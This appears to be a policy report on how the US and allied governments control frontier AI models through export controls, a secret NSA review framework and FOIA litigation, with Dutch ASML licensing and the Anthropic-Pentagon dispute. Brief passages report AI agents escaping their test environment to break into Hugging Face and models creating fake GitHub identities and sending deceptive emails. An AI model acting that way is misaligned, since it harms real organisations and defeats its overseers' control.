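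Claiming that Commerce had exceeded its powers was the natural choice, since ECRA rules out the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so no judge decided whether the claim was right, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling on whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export.

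Four members of the U.S. House (2026), two from each party, had written to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions. They asked whether Commerce had followed the public process for identifying emerging technologies, what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers, and requested a reply by 26 June. No public reply is known. In testimony three weeks later, Kessler answered the question about interagency review and left most of the others open. At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

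On 3 August five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) asked six senior officials for the standards behind such restrictions and for a way to appeal them. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns. Their main objection was that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may turn to Chinese ones. As evidence they cited a blacklisted Chinese AI developer whose share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise reflects investors' expectations and does not show that customers changed suppliers. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, and no answer has become public.

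### The threat of another letter

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may volunteer to show their models to the government before release. After the shutdown, companies had a stronger reason to volunteer. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. No letter about that release has become public. At the July hearing a Democratic congressman, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the order.

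In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he handles the government's relations with AI developers. He compared the controls with old limits on exporting encryption and mentioned the Justice Department as another means of enforcement. He said the government had shown in June that it would act, when it placed Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company refusing to pull back a model whose safeguards users could bypass.

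Michael was talking about companies' willingness to cooperate, whereas Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Both justifications apply when a company refuses to repair a dangerous product. But when an uncooperative company's product is no more dangerous than its rivals', only Michael's is a reason to single it out, and the regulations give BIS no power to punish a company for being difficult.

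The legal doubts hardly weaken the threat. A company that receives a letter must obey it at once or risk prosecution, while a court needs at least weeks to rule on it. Anthropic lost its main product within hours, while investors valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to go public. It chose to negotiate, and the only lawsuit known to have challenged the order ended before a ruling. The threat is much weaker against developers that publish their weights. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain a model once it is published.

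There is a reasonable case for such a power. If users can bypass the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking, a public comment period would come too late, and explaining the problem might help attackers. Amodei himself had argued, days before the letter, that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, provided that outside experts assess them and the law guards against favouritism. A letter is fast, but it can be issued without either protection. Commerce could add some protections afterwards, for example by publishing its reasons once the developer has repaired the fault, or by turning the letter into a public rule, as it did for AI chips in 2022.

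Officials can also threaten export controls without writing anything down. The five senators asked which laws the administration relies on when it tells a company to change a model and mentions an export control as the alternative. They also asked how it records the changes it obtains this way.

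## Export controls in Europe and allied states

Outside the United States, the export controls that matter most for AI hardware are Dutch. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that factories need for the most advanced chips. It also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Chinese factories can still use to make fairly advanced chips. The Netherlands has always required a licence to export EUV machines, and since September 2023 it has also required one for the more precise DUV machines.

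### The Dutch licence rules

European governments usually control exports of goods that the members of an international body have agreed on. For chip-making tools, that body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide by consensus. In March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that consensus was unlikely because Russia, a member, could block the proposal, and it therefore wrote a national list.

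A single minister introduced the Dutch controls without a vote in parliament. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) requires a licence to send the listed equipment anywhere outside the EU, and it mentions neither China nor the United States. The explanatory note justifies the rule on grounds of public security, since the equipment makes chips that can contribute to advanced weapons. The ministry expected only about twenty applications a year. In a February 2024 note that Tech Monitor described, a minister referred to China directly, writing that it was seeking foreign expertise, including Dutch lithography, to make its military technology self-sufficient.

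American pressure played a large part in the Dutch export controls. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025), though he also said the two countries were aligned on China. The United States also claimed control, under its own regulations, over some of ASML's older DUV machines if they had any American content at all, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government adopted a restriction that Washington wanted by extending its control list to two of those models, effective the next day. This returned the licensing decision to the Netherlands. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explained that the company would now apply to the Dutch government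 for licences instead of the American one.

American pressure explains the timing and much of the content of these rules, but Dutch ministers may still have believed the danger was real, since they have resisted when they disagreed. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making equipment, after which Washington could restrict their exports itself. It could also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to China. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected in May to American law reaching Dutch exports, but in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) he declined to describe the talks with Washington, citing diplomatic confidentiality. By November the Dutch tone was sharper: "We will not simply be told what to do" (quoted in Bakolia, 2026, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle as Netherlands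 Vows to Resist*). Congress may attach the bill to its annual defence legislation this month.

Commercial interest could instead explain this resistance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China accounted for a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and that the company's finance chief has said a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%. The government has nevertheless accepted some losses. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says that the government partly revoked a licence for two DUV models around the end of 2023, affecting a small number of Chinese customers.

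### What the Dutch figures leave out

The Dutch foreign ministry publishes a monthly list of licences for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. In January 2025, Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China from 'dual use' export* (2025) reported that the ministry had been leaving most of ASML's sales to China out of its public data since September 2023. Officially, dual-use exports to China in 2023 were €253 million, making it the sixth-largest destination. By Reuters' calculation, China would have been the largest if the ministry had counted the ASML machines.

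The Dutch ministry gave Reuters two reasons for withholding the figures, neither about national security. It said it was required to disclose figures for goods on the EU's common list, such as EUV machines, but not for goods on the new Dutch list. It also said that the figures would be easy to trace to particular companies and would reveal commercially sensitive information. ASML publishes its total sales to China, more than $7 billion in 2024, but not which machines it sold there.

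The commercial reason is valid in that very few companies make the listed equipment, so licence figures could be traced to them. But only one company in the world makes EUV machines, and the ministry accepts that it must disclose those licences, so traceability cannot explain why it treats the two kinds of machine differently. The legal reason, that the ministry has no duty to publish the other figures, does explain the difference, but it does not prevent publication. The ministry has chosen to withhold the figures, and nothing suggests that they are classified. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Reuters that the extra secrecy was in nobody's interest, because accurate knowledge of other states' military capabilities helps to prevent conflict.

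The legal reason now applies to fewer machines. In November 2025 the EU added the more precise DUV machines to its common list. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) kept only the less precise ones on the Dutch list, those whose error in aligning one layer of a chip with the next is between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. By the ministry's reasoning, new licences for the more precise machines should now appear in the published data.

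Those data may still contain little information about China. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its annual report on 2024, counted 855 dual-use licences worth €34.3 billion. Of that, €32.8 billion came under 186 "global" licences, which cover many shipments and often many countries, so the ministry cannot break down their value by destination. Its map of licences shows only individual licences, which make up about 1% of the total value. A separate table lists €250 million in actual exports to China.

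The ministry has also been inconsistent. In August 2025 it told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, that its monthly lists were complete and included every licence for China. This appears to contradict what it had told Reuters seven months earlier, unless the policy had changed or the ministry was counting only goods on the EU list. In October it said it had granted 740 licences for China in five years, but this total included Taiwan, one of the main buyers of advanced chip-making machines. It refused to say how many applications it had rejected.

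### National controls under the EU regulation

The Dutch rules rest on Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on dual-use exports. It sets a common list of controlled goods, and national authorities decide on licences. Article 9 lets a member state control further goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes these national lists, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Once a list is published, Article 10 allows other member states to require a licence for goods on it. Germany could, for example, tell a German exporter that a shipment needs a licence because the goods are on the Dutch list and might be used in ways that threaten public security.

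The regulation also has "catch-all" clauses for unlisted goods. Article 4 requires a licence if an exporter knows, or the authorities inform it, that the goods may help to make weapons of mass destruction or may be put to military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but the Dutch ministry told Nieuwsuur that the embargo is only a political declaration and does not meet the regulation's definition. A Dutch company that knows its unlisted goods will go to a Chinese military customer therefore has no duty to report this, though the ministry says companies often do.

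Nieuwsuur found that ASML supplied an unlisted part in 2024 to a research institute that works on military radar and satellites and belongs to CETC, a Chinese state electronics group. The ministry said it did not comment on individual companies, but that unlisted goods need no licence. It had earlier called deliveries to the Chinese defence industry undesirable.

Dutch officials can close such a gap for a single transaction by imposing an ad hoc licence requirement, which works much like an American is-informed letter. The ministry will not say how often it does this, calling the number commercially confidential. Its report for 2024 lists five "catch-all" licences worth €7 million for sales it approved, but does not include the number of companies that were told they needed a licence or that gave up the sale.

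The regulation requires governments to disclose more about their rules than about their licensing decisions. Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists eight provisions under which governments must publish national measures in the Official Journal, and the Commission and governments have agreed to publish some information on catch-all controls. The European Commission's *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2026) reports that member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion. It gives no breakdown by product or destination for global licences, which made up 47% of the value. If the Dutch ministry uses the same counting method as the Commission, Dutch licences account for about nine-tenths of that 47%.

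### The Commission's plans and the limits of its powers

In a White Paper of January 2024, the Commission proposed four changes: putting goods on the EU list when the international bodies could not agree on them, a high-level political forum, better coordination of new national lists, and an early review of the regulation. It made the first change in the November 2025 update, which, according to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, included items that the member states had endorsed but on which the international bodies had failed to reach unanimity. The Commission used its power to update the list in line with commitments that governments have made in those bodies. Using that power for goods the bodies had not adopted is a strained reading of the text, although neither the Parliament nor the Council objected in the two months allowed.

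The rest is moving more slowly. National experts were still due to discuss the White Paper in March 2026, along with export controls under the EU's wider economic security plans, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026). In June the Commission announced a full evaluation of the regulation, and a public consultation ran until 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Any change to the law would come later and need national governments' agreement. The Dutch government has told parliament that the Commission needs no wider powers over export controls. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the Dutch lower house, a minister called these controls a national competence.

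*How EU industrial policy got its groove back*, published in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in February 2026, argues that pressure from China and the United States let the Commission present industrial policy as a security matter, which made intervention acceptable to governments that had long opposed it. The study identifies three mechanisms that worked without any change to the EU treaties. The Commission created new bodies to coordinate economic security, moved from punishing unfair competition afterwards to screening for risks beforehand, and won over companies by presenting intervention as protection for the single market. The study concludes that securitisation has outpaced formal legal change, and that limited money and divided governments keep the EU from matching American or Chinese spending.

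The study's four cases are chip subsidies, checks on foreign subsidies, joint industrial projects and the supply of critical raw materials. None is an export control, and three are new EU laws. The finding is therefore best read as a claim about treaty powers and budgets, not about legislation in general. Export controls partly fit it, since the Commission lengthened the common control list while the division of powers stayed the same. The finding fits companies less well, since ASML's chief executive has warned that further curbs would push China to build its own machines. Dutch ministers cite the same risk when arguing against Washington.

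### Britain, Australia and the AUKUS exemptions

Britain added its own export controls after leaving the EU. In 2022 it extended its military end-use controls to China. These apply when officials inform an exporter that its goods may be intended for military use, so British officials can stop the kind of sale that the Dutch ministry says its exporters need not report. In April 2024 Britain also began controlling certain quantum and semiconductor technologies that the international bodies had not listed. Northern Ireland remains under the EU regulation, but British officials issue the licences there, and the Commission gives them access to EU governments' records of refused exports.

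Britain, Australia and the United States have gone furthest in exempting one another from export controls, under AUKUS, their 2021 security partnership. In April 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped most licence requirements for dual-use exports to Britain and Australia. In September 2024 the US State Department, which controls arms exports, let approved companies and public bodies in the three countries trade most military goods and technology without licences, apart from a list of excluded items. Britain and Australia created matching permissions.

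Congress had made the American exemption conditional on allies having comparable controls, so Australia tightened its law to get it. Like the American deemed-export rule, the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 restricts sharing controlled technology with certain foreigners inside the country. Doing so without a permit can bring up to ten years in prison. A Melbourne engineer can show missile guidance designs to an American colleague without a permit but not to an Iranian one. The Act has an exception for fundamental research. The American exemption is discretionary, since companies must qualify for it and governments choose which technologies to exclude.

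Companies trading under the exemption do not apply for licences, so licence statistics will cover less of their trade as they use the exemption more. They must keep records, but for inspectors rather than the public.

### Who decides, what is published and who is exempt

| | Who decides | What is published | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS for dual-use goods, with other departments | Regulations, but not individual licences or is-informed letters | Some buyers, by destination, headquarters or use; AUKUS partners for most goods |
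| Netherlands | The foreign trade minister | Rules and monthly licence lists, but not refusals by country or ad hoc requirements | Some exporters with global licences may vet customers themselves |
| EU | Member states grant licences; the Commission updates the common list | National measures and yearly totals | Exporters to listed friendly countries, under general licences |
| Britain | The business department | Rules and quarterly licence statistics | AUKUS partners, and others under open licences |
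| Australia | The defence department | Rules and summary permit figures | AUKUS partners; fundamental research |

European governments also exempt allies, but mainly according to where the goods are going. One EU general licence covers most listed goods going to Britain, the United States, Australia, Japan and a few other countries, and exporters used it for €8.6 billion of goods in 2024. Unlike the American chip rules, it applies regardless of where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. The Dutch also describe their controls as neutral between countries, with each application judged on its merits, whereas American rules list countries for which applications will normally be refused.

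Global licences shift part of the security check to the exporting company. In some cases, a Dutch exporter with an approved compliance programme may choose its own customers within the limits of the licence, which exclude military users. This exempts the exporter from prior review of each sale, and the exemption covers far more trade by value than individual licences do.

Under the case-by-case approach, the real policy depends on individual decisions, so the lack of public data matters more. The public cannot find out how many advanced DUV machines the Dutch have licensed for China, how many they have refused, or how often they have privately ordered a company to seek a licence. At the end of November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls had no loopholes, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). The MATCH Act's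 sponsors believe that allied controls are too weak. The unpublished Dutch licensing figures for China could help settle that dispute.

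## Classified tests and an unpublished review framework

The Dutch ministry withholds its licensing figures without having classified them, but American officials have used stronger kinds of secrecy for their tests of new AI models. President Trump ordered a classified test. In October 2026, the government claimed national security secrecy for the rules on submitting models to that test, although a White House official had said in August that the rules were unclassified.

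### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a framework for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies use it to set a threshold, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final say after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls this a significant choice because an intelligence agency now leads the evaluation of commercial products. The Federal Register text has no other definition of a covered model and leaves unclear whether the director rules on each model or only on the threshold.

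The framework is voluntary. A developer that is still building a model can ask whether it will count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as a delay before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else.

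Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later, when its letter of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off two models. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls such actions a "stark contradiction" of the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. They did not contradict the order's text, but they did contradict its promise of a voluntary scheme.

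Conner argues that the scheme now works as licensing in all but name. He cites an 8 July news report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to release GPT-5.6 widely. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

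An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days for the review instead of 30, according to an analysis on Mondaq. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The 30 days therefore look more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long a good test takes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review will miss risks if it is too short, if the criteria are too narrow or if major developers decline to take part.

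### The framework that invited firms saw

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies the next day, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. Officials told the firms that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor.

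Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They said it covers closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) with state-of-the-art abilities that could threaten national security. One of them told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.

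During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of it. The limit on employees would fill a gap in most proposals for regulating AI, which ignore that companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an unreleased model was partly responsible.

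The framework apparently leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The order contains no such exception, since its threshold depends only on hacking ability. If the reports are right, a model could be as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and still not be covered, because its developer plans to release the weights. The government could hardly have expected Chinese developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to volunteer their models for an NSA test. American developers of open models are unsure whether they may submit theirs. Some would welcome the lighter burden, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

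In September, a coalition of more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is publicly known only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive".

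### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-partisan group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Act for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July under the same order. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days, and the group sued on 1 September.

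The group did not ask for the secret tests or the threshold. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking, so the framework's procedures should be public. It also cites an unnamed White House official who told the news site Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

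In September, Protect Democracy agreed with the government to narrow its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still refused to hand over the key documents. The government's letter of 30 October came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page.

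| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | Exemption 1 (classified), Exemption 3 (another law forbids release), Exemption 5 (privileged) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Exemption 5 (privileged) |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | Exemption 1 (classified), Exemption 3 (another law forbids release), Exemption 4 (commercially confidential) |

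Only the government can lift a classification or waive its own privilege, but a company can waive the commercial confidentiality that protects information it supplied. OpenAI could publish a list of its own customers if confidentiality were the only obstacle, but the government also claims that the messages are classified.

The classification claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or somebody may have classified the framework afterwards, which the rules allow under certain conditions. Or a few passages may refer to the secret threshold. The government would normally black out those passages and release the rest, but it says it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages.

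The government claims that another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, forbids release. Congress passed that act to encourage companies to tell the government about hacking threats, and the act keeps what they share out of public records. It fits a company's report of an attack much better than a framework that the government wrote itself.

Privilege is a more obvious ground for withholding the draft order than for withholding the framework. The draft order includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. One form of privilege protects debate before a decision, but the framework is a finished policy that officials had described to outside companies. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which covers confidential advice to the president. Courts treat it as harder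 to overcome than the others, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. In a case about a legal memo on boat strikes, a judge this autumn rejected the government's other privilege claims but was still considering the presidential communications claim.

In the index, the government says it derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that an AI company proposes its customers and officials then clear them. The messages start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was choosing who could use the most capable models before it had finished the rules for doing so.

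The privileged draft was the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The published order cites only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute for the framework. The index does not describe any record as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no ruling or release has come to light since. The judge can ask to read the 60 pages in private, which would settle whether the government could release any of them.

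### What outsiders cannot know or contest

Suppose a small American company trains a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The order lets the company ask the government whether the model is covered, but the company cannot work out the answer beforehand, so it must plan its release and financing without knowing whether to allow for a government review. If it was not invited to the August briefing, it also does not know what the review involves. Semafor reports concern in the industry that such firms will not volunteer because they know too little about the scheme.

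Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign company may also face objections from its own government if it gives an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency.

A firm that does not get early access has even less information. A security company that learns a rival is already using a new model to find weaknesses cannot tell whether officials rejected the company, the developer never proposed it or nobody considered it. The government has published no criteria for trusted partners and no way to appeal. The order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, a standard clause in executive orders. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) adds that independent programmers who maintain open-source software seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners. That is probably right if officials do work from customer lists, though much critical infrastructure depends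 on these programmers' code.

Secrecy also makes favouritism impossible to rule out. Conner imagines the administration letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has produced evidence of this, but honest officials cannot show that they acted fairly, because the list that would clear them is secret.

State legislators have also had to work without the federal rules. Protect Democracy's lawyers told the court that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the framework. Independent evaluators do not know whether the federal review checks for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents left their test environment and coordinated a break-in. Congress is somewhat better placed, because officials can brief its members in secret. But Hickok (2026)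 observes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no report to Congress, not even an unclassified summary.

### The case for secret tests

Merve Hickok criticizes the order, but she also gives the best reason for classifying the test. Adversaries who studied it could work out which attack methods the government can detect and which it would miss.

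The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The list of trusted partners may also be sensitive, because attackers could use it to identify banks and utilities that had no early access to the model and might still have unrepaired flaws. The review also gathers valuable information in one place, and the Congressional Research Service notes that details of unreleased models in federal systems could become a target.

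Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argues instead in a column that the government is hiding very little, because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe. He thinks the real use of the review is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for "offensive cyber capabilities and defenses", and that a government would want to keep this private anyway.

This is a good argument for keeping results secret, but it makes the rules of the review more important. A government that wants to use a model's hacking skills has different interests from one that is checking whether the model is safe to sell. The order requires safeguards on how officials may use the models they receive, which the agencies were to set out in the framework. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may keep what it learns in those 30 days for its own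 operations.

The government could publish its thresholds, procedures and legal authority without releasing any test results. An attacker would gain nothing from knowing the legal authority, who conducts the review, how long it takes, what a trusted partner must show or how to appeal. Publishing an exact threshold score would encourage companies to aim just under it, but the government could describe in general terms the kind of ability that triggers a review. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* takes a similar view, accepting that some technical details may need to stay classified but arguing that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around".

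Hickok and Albergotti both compare the review with other safety testing. Regulators publish their methods for approving drugs, and the government crash-tests cars and publishes the data (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The comparison is weak for test results, because AI results might help someone attack a power station and crash data would not. It is much stronger for test methods, and Protect Democracy asked only for the methods.

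Even some test results can be published. In August the British AI Security Institute disclosed that, in its cybersecurity tests, two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day. These publications described serious failures, including the testers' own, but left out the detail that would help an attacker most.

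Secrecy about the procedures also undermines the scheme, because a voluntary review protects the country only if developers take part, and the firms that know least about it are the least likely to do so. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only large companies have read the rules.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In June, before the framework existed, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) predicted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that if governments decided access to AI models as a security matter, the result would be what she calls fragmentation, exclusion and capture. She accepts that the most capable models deserve attention from security officials and that there are good reasons to release them in stages. She objects that a few people decide who gets access, on terms that nobody else can see.

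She uses "fragmentation" to mean that every company and government invents its own levels of access. Anthropic and OpenAI already had separate schemes for giving security researchers access to their stronger models, and the order added a government preview that comes before all of them. Independent safety evaluators have no agreed standard for how much access they need. Even the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, though the EU's powers to inspect models are at least based on a published law.

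The evidence since June mostly supports her. Officials from several offices share the review, and the government cleared trusted partners in 28 messages to AI companies.

Exclusion, in Hurel's sense, affects every country except the United States. She expects allies to build their own models and poorer countries to rely more on open ones, which are often Chinese. One of her examples is Singapore, whose national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. But some of the projects she lists cannot be reactions to the American order. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, was announced in February, four months before the order. At least one ally also still had access in July, when the British institute was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Protect Democracy's lawyers cite press reports that the White House has refused to reveal whether any foreign government is a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open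 Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Hurel is mainly worried about the government shaping what companies sell, which is the reverse of "capture" in its usual sense, where an industry gains control of its regulator. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and one that the Pentagon has just named a supply-chain risk is in no position to refuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to agree, because close ties to security agencies can bring contracts and an advantage over competitors. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits this account well. The smaller companies that Nolan describes fear capture in the usual sense, in which a few dominant firms influence rules that others never see. Both can occur together, since a government can pressure the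 same companies it consults.

Hurel also warned that the debate focused too much on closed models. She noted that some open models were coming close to the best closed ones in tests of hacking ability, and that an attacker's skill and tools matter as well as the model. If the reports about the framework are accurate, officials later wrote rules with the same focus on closed models.

To address these problems, she proposes shared, published standards, but admits that these take longer to agree than security measures do. She therefore suggests starting with just what triggers a review and what an organisation must show to become a trusted partner. The government has published neither, although on 3 December it published deadlines for the separate White House accord with AI companies, Reuters reported.

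## How courts and legislatures have limited security measures

Companies and campaigners who object to a secret or sudden security measure can sue, and Congress can question officials or change the law. In the most important court fight over AI so far, between Anthropic and the Pentagon, two courts ruled within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

### Why judges defer, and what they still check

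American judges usually accept the government's view of how serious a threat is. The Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and officials have intelligence that judges lack. A judge who wrongly lifts a security measure may also do harm that no later ruling can undo. Congress sometimes reduces the courts' role further, as when it exempted BIS from most court review.

Judges still check whether a statute gave officials the power they used, whether officials followed the required steps, whether they violated a constitutional right, and sometimes whether the reason they gave was the real one. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for terrorist groups, but added that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". In the xAI pollution case, Judge Brown ruled against the government based only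 on the wording of the Clean Air Act. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2020 that a security aim does not make EU law inapplicable.

Winning on procedure may not help a company much. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the case of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company reply. The judges sent the labelling decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, so the label stayed.

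### The dispute over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Pentagon security officials vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

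In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon officials objected to any company having a veto over military operations.

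On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The first measure would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two statutes that Congress had written to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The legal website Lawfare noted that no court had interpreted either statute and that no American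 company was known to have received such a designation.

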